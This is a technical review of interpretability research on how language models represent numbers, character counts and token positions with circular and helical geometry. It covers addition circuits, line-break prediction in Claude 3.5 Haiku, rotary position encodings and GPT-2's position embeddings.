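Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. The neurons therefore matter for the sums that their descriptions predict.

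But the Fourier account predicts much the same thing. A neuron that responds to odd sums has a period of 2, and one that responds to a broad range of sums is close to a slow wave. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron that fires for the odd sum of an even and an odd number, and another that fires for the sum of two even numbers. These neurons are heuristics in Nikankin's terms and the two halves of the circle with period 2 in Feucht's. Removing both made Llama more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

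The spectrum alone also can't distinguish rules from rotation. A rule that favours every number ending in 5 produces equal spikes at periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, although nothing rotates. Zhou and colleagues reported no spike at 3.3, so the layers they studied probably didn't use exact last-digit rules alone.

The two accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of separate rules, while Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period combine to point at the right remainder on their circle. For layer 18 of Llama, the second description is more informative because it predicts which neurons work together. But it may miss some neurons that track size, since most of the new errors with only the 28 neurons left in that layer came when both numbers were large.

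### Digits and parallel paths

In the digit account, the model represents 36 as a 3 and a 6. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle. The probes recovered every digit of 91% of unseen numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was at most 20%.

They also moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The best comparable method, which shifted numbers along a line, succeeded in under 1%. The circles therefore affect the output but usually don't determine it exactly.

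This account and the helix are identical for the last digit, since both use a circle with period 10, but they differ for the tens digit. A digit code puts 40 to 49 at a single point, 144° round the circle, while a wave of period 100 spreads them from 144° to 176.4°. Levy and Geva's probe couldn't distinguish the two, because it can rotate the whole circle back by 16.2°, which puts all ten numbers closer to 144° than to the position of any other digit. Rounding to the nearest digit position then gives the right tens digit every time. If the wave were noisy, the probe's mistakes would be concentrated in numbers ending in 0 or 9, which would be easy to check.

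Levy and Geva describe how models represent numbers, but not how models add them. Adding 36 and 59 digit by digit requires carrying a 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a network that is easier to interpret and traces how the parts of this replacement affect one another. It found two paths that together give the answer without an explicit carry. One estimates a sum of about 92, and the other looks up 6 + 9 and finds that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

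This resembles Zhou's division into size and remainder, and it also predicts errors of 10 if the estimate is off by more than 5. But here the model finds the last digit from a table of digit pairs instead of an angle. The table is still periodic, since a neuron that responds to 6 + 9 also responds to 16 + 29 and so has a period of 10 in each number. We would have to test whether the neurons for different digit pairs work together as a circle or independently. The trace describes the replacement network, so any conclusion about the original model depends on how closely the two match.

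### One adder for several kinds of input

The circles and the rules would be more useful to a model that could apply them to different kinds of question, as Llama does with numbers and months. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied this reuse in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. Some of the problems used variables. For example, given "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", the model had to answer 36.

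Exoo and colleagues kept about 30% of the number pairs out of training, including when variables stood for the numbers. The model still correctly solved 99.4% of problems with these pairs. It also correctly solved 99.6% of problems in which a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training.

The attention layers find the numbers that the variables stand for and pass them to a single MLP, which adds them. The MLP's input is nearly the same whether the problem contains variables or plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the network and gave it every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% right. The inputs to its neurons were sums of two cosines, one for each number, as in other networks trained on modular addition.

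Exoo and colleagues used a periodic task and analysed only one training run in detail, so the result is weak evidence about how language models handle ordinary sums. It does show that a network can learn a periodic adder and then use it on new kinds of input. Their model learned to add plain numbers first and to handle variables later.

### Models that write one digit at a time

GPT-J and Llama can write a number such as 95 as a single token, but many newer models write each digit separately, which makes it more natural to explain their addition digit by digit. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on long sums handled the digit positions in parallel and used different methods for different positions.

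Models usually write the leftmost digit first, so they need to know the carry before they have written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

carry potential = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

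The true carry is this number rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the number is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. For 36 + 54, the number is exactly 1, so a slightly low estimate would lose the carry and give 80 instead of 90. Wen and colleagues found that errors were most common near these whole-number thresholds. In a two-dimensional map of the final layer, the activations formed a cluster for each output digit and varied smoothly with the carry potential within each cluster.

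GPT-J doesn't seem to fail this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether its answers were 10 too low more often when the last digits added up to 10 or more, and found no significant difference.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the periodic code in a newer model, using Google's Gemma4-12B-it on sums and differences between 0 and 99. In layer 43 of 48, they found 22 directions that largely determine the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions between two problems swapped the full answers in 69% to 86% of cases.

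Using only the 11 directions closest to the Fourier features kept 84% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but 23% in Gemma. The other 11 directions kept 7% in Gemma, so most of the effect there needed both sets. Moving Llama's activation to a new point on the circles made the intended number its top answer 52% of the time, compared with about 5% for Gemma, which is close to chance. Trying other layers and token positions didn't help. Yet Gemma's activations do form a circle with period 10, in the right order, from layer 35 onwards.

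Nine of Gemma's 22 directions help choose the next digit, and the other 13 contain information about later digits. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping the activations along these 13 directions left that digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other answer in 78% of cases. The whole answer is therefore present before Gemma writes its first digit, but mostly outside the visible circles. Gemma and Llama differ in training and design as well as in how they split numbers into tokens, so this comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

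## Counting characters in a line: a curve with ripples

Gemma's number circles are easy to see but have little effect on its answers. An oscillation can also be a side effect of a representation that the model uses. The best-studied example comes from a non-arithmetic task, counting the characters in a line.

Much of the text used to train language models, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width, and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include these numbers, because tokens come without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped a varied collection of prose to maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters,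 in steps of five, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability.

In one example, the limit is 50 characters per line. The last line is 42 characters long after the word "called", and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, "aluminum" needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the right prediction is a line break. If the prompt describes tin instead, the word fits.

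### A count stored along a curve

A linear probe could read the number of characters since the last line break from Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 almost perfectly (R² of 0.985). Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Despite the probe's accuracy, the averages do not lie along a straight line. It took six components to explain 95% of their variance, while a straight line would need only one. In the first three components, the averages follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix. PCA turns any smooth curve into waves, so this appearance alone is weak evidence of a periodic code.

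They also described the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features responded to the count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this arrangement "tiling". The ranges get wider as the count increases, so Haiku represents long lines less precisely. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing.

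The activations are noisy, and a probe trained to pick the exact count was typically off by about five characters. Spacing 150 counts along a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise, would make the vectors for high counts very long. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

### Why the similarities ring

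The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", a term from signal processing. They found it in the average activations, the probes and the crosscoder features, and in Haiku's representations of rows and columns in tables. Researchers had already seen it in GPT-2's learned position embeddings.

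Their explanation starts with an ideal code that has no ringing. It places 150 values around a circle and gives each a vector that is similar to those of its near neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The table of similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the top five eigenvectors: a constant, a sine and cosine with one cycle, and a sine and cosine with two. This loses the faster waves, which a narrow peak needs.

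If the original peak is very narrow, the five remaining waves have almost equal strength. The similarity between two values separated by an angle θ is then close to

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

| Places apart, out of 150 | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 44 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.2 |

The ideal similarities had a single peak and no oscillation. The ripples appeared only because we cut the number of dimensions.

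A simulation gave the same result without eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and arranged them in a cycle. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. In three dimensions the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found in representations of colours, dates and years. The ringing came from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions, since neither the forces nor the data contained a wave.

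Karkada and colleagues, whose theory explains the circle of months, explain such ripples differently. In their theory the ripples are the faster waves, and there are enough dimensions to hold every link between words, so nothing needs to be squeezed. The two accounts are compatible because they explain different observations. With enough dimensions, the similarities match the links, so if the links fade steadily with distance, the similarities don't rebound. A PCA plot would still show ripples, because each component is a separate wave. Similarities that rebound are therefore better evidence of squeezing than ripples in a PCA plot. Karkada's theory would also need extending to cover character counts, because it is about words that appear together.

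Karkada and colleagues found that each faster wave they included let a linear probe decode the year from word embeddings more precisely.

Ripples also occur in vision networks. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how the image classifier InceptionV1 represents the orientation of a curve, and found 18.3% of the variance in waves with two cycles per full turn and 12.0% in waves with three. A null model with a one-cycle wave and random noise had almost no variance at those frequencies, which rules out noise as the source. The result doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the ripples, because any set of narrow, smooth responses would also contain the faster waves.

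### What Haiku uses

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

They then changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count c:

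new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and changed the previous token's count to match. Altering only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the position along the curve, though it doesn't show what the ripples do.

Haiku then compares the count with the width of the line, using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. It stores the width of each earlier line at the line break that ends it, on a curve similar to the count's. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one weight matrix and the earlier line break's activation by another, and the dot product of the results is the attention score. A boundary head's matrices rotated the two curves so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width.

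A single circle shows why this works. Put the count i at the angle wi and the width k at the angle wk, then rotate the counts by wε. The score is

cos(w(k − i − ε))

This is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width. It has the same form as the Clock score in modular addition. If the counts and widths were on a straight line, their product would grow with both numbers and would not peak near the end of the line of text.

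To slide Haiku's curve along itself, a head has to rotate each of the curve's several waves by its own angle. This is possible for a curve built from Fourier waves, but generally not for the curves in the sphere simulation. A shortage of dimensions therefore explains the ringing, but not why a head can slide Haiku's curve this way.

A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances to the end of the line. One head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the distances. Two dimensions explain 92% of this curve's variance. Again, removing these dimensions mainly hurt the prediction of line breaks, and substituting other values changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

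Late in the network, Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

The ringing carries over into the attention scores, so a width far from the right one can get a small positive score, or rebound. The softmax exponentiates the scores to compute the attention weights. In the five-dimensional example, the peak is 1 and the far side of the circle is 0.2. If the scores were ten times as large, they would be 10 and 2, and the peak would get e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight. The curve, including the faster waves that make it precise, is therefore part of the mechanism, while the rebound is a by-product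 that the softmax mostly suppresses. One could test this by setting the rebound scores to zero and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

Haiku builds the curve by adding the outputs of several heads in its first layer, not by rotating a vector as it processes the line. Each head's output lies along a nearly straight line, but their sum is curved. The heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

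Because these heads have to locate the last line break, Gurnee and colleagues tried to disrupt them by inserting other characters. In listings of changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where counting may need to restart. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted Haiku's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

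### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several model families:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
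| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

Sinii and Balagansky found that the stronger models had smooth curves with the counts in order. In the three models they checked for sparse features, the features peaked at different counts along the line. Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, because even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. They attribute this to training data.

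Unlike in Haiku, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, and three components were usually enough, compared with six in Haiku. Fewer components may have been enough because Sinii and Balagansky used only one line width. The characters used and the characters remaining therefore always added up to about 150, so the probes couldn't be used to separate the two. Gurnee and colleagues had mixed many widths.

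Sinii and Balagansky also measured how fast the curve turns in its first two principal components. One full turn took about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, almost exactly the width of the lines. This match is suspicious, because smooth data without any repetition can produce a period equal to its range. The direction of the turn, which they report as clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, is meaningless because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

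In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked at longer lines in Llama-3.1-8B. A helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts up to 300, because the curve didn't make a second turn. So the 155 characters are not the period of a repeating code like the ones for numbers.

Llama uses the curve to place line breaks. Removing the curve's top three components raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing an idealized helix, made from probes for a sine, a cosine and the count itself, had little effect within the 150-character range, perhaps because other directions contain the same information.

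Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to Llama's weights to move its activations towards various target shapes, without rewarding correct predictions. They tested the results at widths of up to 300:

| Training target | Average error, in characters |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
| Helix in random directions | 10.6 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Circle | 8.2 |
| The count itself | 7.9 |
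| Helix | 7.3 |
| Correct next token | 4.6 |

They take the improvement as support for the geometric account. It is good evidence that a clearer count helps, but the helix did only slightly better than training Llama so that a fixed probe would output the correct count. Copying the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

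None of this tests the boundary heads. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found similar heads in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by asking it to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. They respond at different stages of the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end.

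The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from shorter strings, Llama predicted that the new string would end at about the shorter length. Inside the heads, the curves for current position and target length lined up, and their similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku. The curves matched closely in two heads and were slightly skewed in the third.

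Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where these heads' output signalled an approaching end, and found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it extends the finding to a different model and to lengths measured in words as well as characters.

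## Position encodings: frequencies that are built in

Haiku's first-layer heads estimate the length of a line from the number of tokens since the last line break, so they depend on the distance to that break. Attention alone doesn't provide this distance. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, the vectors that a head computes from the two tokens it compares. In the first layer, two copies of a word have the same key wherever they are in the text.

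Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that a head without position information can't reliably attend to the previous token. If the last two tokens of a text are identical, they get equal weight, so the previous token gets less than half. Later layers can in principle work out positions because tokens can't attend to those after them, but designers usually supply positions directly.

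### From added waves to rotations

The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed vector to each token's embedding. For position t, the vector consists of pairs

sin(θᵢt), cos(θᵢt), with θᵢ = 10,000^(−2(i−1)/d) and i = 1, …, d/2

where d is the length of the vector. The first pair oscillates fastest and the last one slowest. The dot product of the vectors for positions t and s is the sum of cos(θᵢ(t − s)) over all the pairs, so it is shift-invariant. The attention scores needn't be, because the model mixes these vectors with the token embeddings and multiplies the result by learned weights.

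RoPE uses the same list of frequencies but applies it to the queries and keys themselves, in every layer. Each pair of coordinates that it rotates is an arrow in a plane, turned by θᵢ times the token's position. Here d is the number of coordinates in one head's query. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Turning the query's arrow by θᵢt and the key's by θᵢs changes that angle by θᵢ(t − s). With Δ = t − s, the score is therefore

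score = Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(θᵢΔ + φᵢ)

where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the arrows and φᵢ is the angle between them before the rotation.

Pair i repeats every 2π/θᵢ tokens. For a head with 128 coordinates, and so 64 pairs, the wavelengths are:

| Pair | Wavelength in tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 17 | 63 |
| 33 | 628 |
| 49 | 6,283 |
| 64 | about 54,000 |

In a text of 8,192 tokens, the first 50 pairs complete at least one full turn and the other 14 do not. The number 10,000 is called the base, and raising it slows every pair except the first. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which stretches the longest wavelength to about 2.6 million tokens.

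Training can't change these wavelengths, so what matters is how large it makes each wave, |qᵢ| |kᵢ|, and with what phase.

### Does attention fade with distance?

RoPE's designers argued that it helps because it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does roughly fade this way if every query and key is a vector of ones, because all the cosines start at 1 and then drift out of step. For 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the cosines average 0.67 at an offset of 10 tokens, 0.48 at 100, and 0.16 at 1,000.

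Barbero and colleagues object that real queries and keys don't start out aligned. Take any query and make the key a copy of it, with each arrow turned forward by N steps' worth of rotation. The score becomes

Σᵢ |qᵢ|² cos(θᵢ(Δ − N))

which is largest at an offset of exactly N tokens. A head can therefore prefer any distance it likes. They also prove that if queries and keys are independent random vectors, the average score is zero at every distance. This second result is less relevant, since training makes queries and keys anything but independent.

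The original claim is still partly supported. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* that nearby tokens score higher than very distant ones when the score is averaged over the content of the tokens, provided that content adds a positive amount on average. In a trained model with 7 billion parameters, this condition held for all 1,000 pairs of positions that they sampled, up to 64,000 tokens apart. However, with a base of 500,000, the theorem only compares offsets of 2 or 3 tokens with offsets of more than 500,000. Individual heads could also prefer some other distance even if there is a weak preference for nearby tokens on average.

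### Which frequencies Gemma uses

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| in Google's Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each, to see which pairs a trained model relies on. The product of the two lengths is the most that a pair can add to a score. On average over ten Shakespeare quotations, the lengths were by far the greatest for the slowest pairs in every layer. The fast pairs stood out only in some heads, mainly in the first and last layers. Text in Italian and Chinese, Python code and arithmetic gave similar results.

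RoPE doesn't rotate the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on, and they showed no such preference. The pattern in the queries and keys therefore probably comes from the rotation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the long arrows are also in the slow pairs. They begin at a wavelength of about 23,000 tokens, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma. Because the two models have different bases, these wavelengths fall at quite different places in their lists of pairs. In both models, whether a pair has long arrows seems to depend on how slowly it turns rather than on its place in the list.

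But length only sets an upper limit on a pair's influence. If a slow pair adds the same amount to every score, the softmax cancels it out, however long the arrows are. Finding out what the pairs do requires looking at individual heads.

### Fast pairs and fixed offsets

Some of Gemma's heads attend almost entirely by position. In the first layer, one head makes each token attend to itself and another makes it attend to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found that such heads consistently put unusual weight on the fastest-rotating pairs.

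The formula for a preferred distance explains why. For a previous-token head, N is 1, so a single pair gives a score of |q|² cos(θ(Δ − 1)). If |q|² is 10, the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per token, gives the previous token a score of 10 and its neighbours 5.4. After the softmax, the previous token gets about 100 times as much weight as either neighbour. With a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token, |q|² would have to be about 900 million to give the same advantage.

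One fast pair isn't enough to single out the previous token. It completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so a token 45 places back scores 0.9998 times as much as the previous one. In Gemma's second-fastest pair, the same distant token scores −0.99 times as much, so combining the two pairs helps separate the tokens. Networks that add modulo 113 use several frequencies for the same reason.

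To test whether Gemma follows this recipe, they compared the actual scores with the highest scores possible for arrows of those lengths. In the first-layer head that attends to the current token, most scores they list for that token were 70% to 81% of the maximum, which suggests that the queries and keys are nearly aligned. In the previous-token head, the scores for the previous token reached only 18% to 45% of the maximum. These were still well above the scores for the current token, but this head follows the recipe much less closely than the other one.

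In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for heads that gave, on average, at least 10% of their attention to tokens at one particular offset from 0 to 4. Most of these heads kept at least half of this attention when the text was random tokens, so they don't depend much on content. Before the rotation, the queries or the keys of such a head pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. This makes the lengths and starting angles in the formula almost constant, so its value depends almost entirely on Δ.

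They also intervened on the frequencies, dividing the pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds and leaving six pairs in one third unrotated. Attention to the preferred offset fell most when the six pairs were fast, less when they were medium, and least when they were slow. This is better evidence than arrow lengths because it shows which rotations the heads depend on.

Cheng and colleagues describe these heads as intrinsic to the architecture, but the pattern's appearance on random text shows only that it doesn't depend on the prompt. The directions of the queries and keys come from trained weights, so training determines how the architecture's built-in waves are combined.

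### Slow pairs and content

A slow pair hardly turns over the length of a text, so a model can use it to compare what tokens mean, almost regardless of where they are. One of Gemma's heads uses both slow and fast pairs. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, using fast pairs to find the right position. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text.

For the second job it relies on a slow pair with a wavelength of about 31,000 tokens. Before the usual scaling, this pair adds about 25 to the score of the opening marker and subtracts about 85 from the score of an ordinary token. We can calculate from the vectors Barbero and colleagues report that at a distance of 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of Gemma's context, the pair still adds about 21 for the marker and subtracts about 106 for an ordinary token. At around 11,000 tokens, it would start to lower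 the marker's score. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that a head with a single rotating pair can't keep attending to a particular token once the text is long enough.

This suggests that raising the base helps by keeping the slowest pair nearly still, which leaves it free to carry information about content. Developers had usually explained the change as a way to slow the fading of attention with distance. In Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens, even the slowest pair would complete about two turns with a base of 10,000. With a base of 500,000, it completes only about a twentieth of a turn.

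If the slowest pairs are there for content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. To test this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on two data sets and left some of the pairs unrotated. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Pairs rotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
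| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

As predicted, leaving out the slowest quarter did no harm. The improvement is only 0.5% on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2, too small to count for much without repeated runs. The third row is more surprising, because on Wikipedia the model did just as well without rotating the fastest quarter. That quarter includes every pair with a wavelength below about 60 tokens, the pairs best suited to previous-token heads. The model must have got position information some other way, perhaps by using larger weights on medium pairs or by combining several layers. So a trained model's use of certain frequencies doesn't show that it needed them.

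### Pairs that don't help over long distances

Fast pairs should be useless for finding a fact that could be anywhere in a long document. Over an unknown distance of thousands of tokens, a fast pair may rotate to any angle, so it is as likely to lower the right token's score as to raise it. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, first tested this in a small model that had to learn queries and keys for looking up stored values. The model used all the coordinates without RoPE, but with RoPE it gave little weight to the fast ones, and removing them hardly affected its performance.

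They then gave three language models questions together with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the heads that attended most to the documents, they removed some of the 128 coordinates. The accuracies, averaged over three positions of the right document, were:

| Coordinates removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
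| Fastest 32 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

Distance mattered too, at least in Llama and OLMo. When Llama lost its slowest 16 coordinates, its accuracy fell to 14% if the answer was in the first document, but stayed at 52% if it was in the last one, right before the question.

Removing the same number of coordinates from each end is a sensible but imperfect control, because the slow coordinates tend to have larger values and removing them takes away more of the score. The results for the fast coordinates don't have this problem. These coordinates make up a quarter of each query and do almost nothing for this task in these heads, although they are important in heads that look for the previous token.

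### Letting each head choose

If heads need different frequencies, giving them all the same list seems wasteful. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the frequencies trainable, separately for each head or small group of heads. They started with a one-head transformer whose task was to detect whether a certain token lay within a window of positions. As they widened the window, the head switched to lower-frequency pairs, as Fourier analysis predicts, since only a narrow peak needs high frequencies. Most of the head's pairs had the wrong frequency under the standard list and did very little, but all of them contributed once the frequencies were trainable.

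In four language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, AdaRoPE's average score on seven standard tests was 0.9 percentage points higher than RoPE's. AdaRoPE also gives each head a trainable factor that sharpens or flattens its attention, so the gain doesn't come from frequencies alone. In the smallest Llama-style model, RoPE scored 50.7 and the full AdaRoPE method scored 51.2. Separate frequencies for each head without the extra factor scored 50.8, and one trainable list of frequencies shared by all heads scored 50.9. These differences are too small to show that heads need their own frequencies.

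The results on longer texts are more convincing. Wang and colleagues extended the context of SmolLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only the frequencies and the sharpening factors. On long-context tests at the full length, the model scored 15.8 with separate frequencies and 10.7 with a shared list.

Unlike RoPE's frequencies, these are learned, so we can use them to learn something about the model. In the models trained from scratch, deeper layers had slower frequencies on average. But when an existing model was adapted to longer texts, its early layers moved towards slower frequencies and its deeper layers towards faster ones. The first trend may therefore reflect how those models were trained rather than a general difference in what early and deep layers do.

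### A helix that nobody designed

GPT-2 uses a table of trainable vectors, one for each of its 1,024 positions, instead of fixed sinusoids or rotations. It adds the vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. Nothing in this design specifies that position 7 comes just before position 8, or that the vectors should form waves.

Yet the vectors form a helix. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on the table and found that three of the 768 dimensions explained about 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2. In those three dimensions, the positions lie in order along a coil. Yedidia found a clear helix in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 examined, all but the largest, GPT-2-XL. The token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so the model can add token and position embeddings without mixing up their information.

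A straight line would also keep the positions in order, and would need only one dimension. Readers of the post suggested that a helix makes it easier to look back a fixed number of tokens, N, because the same rotation and shift move every point to the one N places earlier. They also pointed out that GPT-2 rescales its activations before each attention layer, which would largely erase a position stored as distance along a line. Both ideas resemble the explanation for Haiku's character counts, but the readers tested neither on GPT-2's position table.

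### Is smoothness enough?

A curved path through three principal components is weak evidence of rotation, since PCA turns any smooth curve into waves. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, argue that smoothness is in fact the main explanation. They studied activations at every layer and split each one into four parts:

activation = overall average + position part + context part + remainder

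The position part for the tenth token, for example, is the average activation at that position over thousands of texts, minus the overall average. The context part for a text is the average activation over all positions in that text, minus the overall average. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position parts lay mostly in about 8 to 13 dimensions and usually formed a smooth, curving path. The context parts clustered by topic and were nearly at right angles to the position parts.

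Song and Zhong then took the table of similarities between the position parts and applied a two-dimensional cosine transform. In GPT-2, the three slowest frequencies along each axis accounted for 95% of the power, and the ten slowest for 99.7%. They prove that this has to happen in any sufficiently smooth table. If G holds the similarities between T positions, k slow cosines can reproduce it with an error of at most

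error / T ≤ 6M / (8k)^m

where M is the largest m-th difference in the table, a measure of how abruptly it changes. In a smooth table M is small, so a few slow waves are enough. The theorem doesn't mention attention or rotation, and it would apply equally to temperatures along a road.

Smoothness therefore explains why the position parts need few dimensions and contain mostly slow waves, but it doesn't fully explain a helix. If similarity only fades with distance along an open range of positions, PCA gives each component its own frequency and produces a bent curve, as it does for a random walk. A helix needs a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, and if it has several turns, the similarity between positions has to fall and then rise again with distance. GPT-2's position embeddings do show this rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to fitting many distinct values into a few dimensions.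 Yedidia also found more turns in the five versions of GPT-2 trained at Stanford than in OpenAI's four, although the two groups share a design.

The shape also varies between models. In Llama 2, which uses RoPE and has no position table, the position part was much smaller than in GPT-2. On web text, more than 95% of its variance lay along a single direction in most early layers, so any spiral there is minor.

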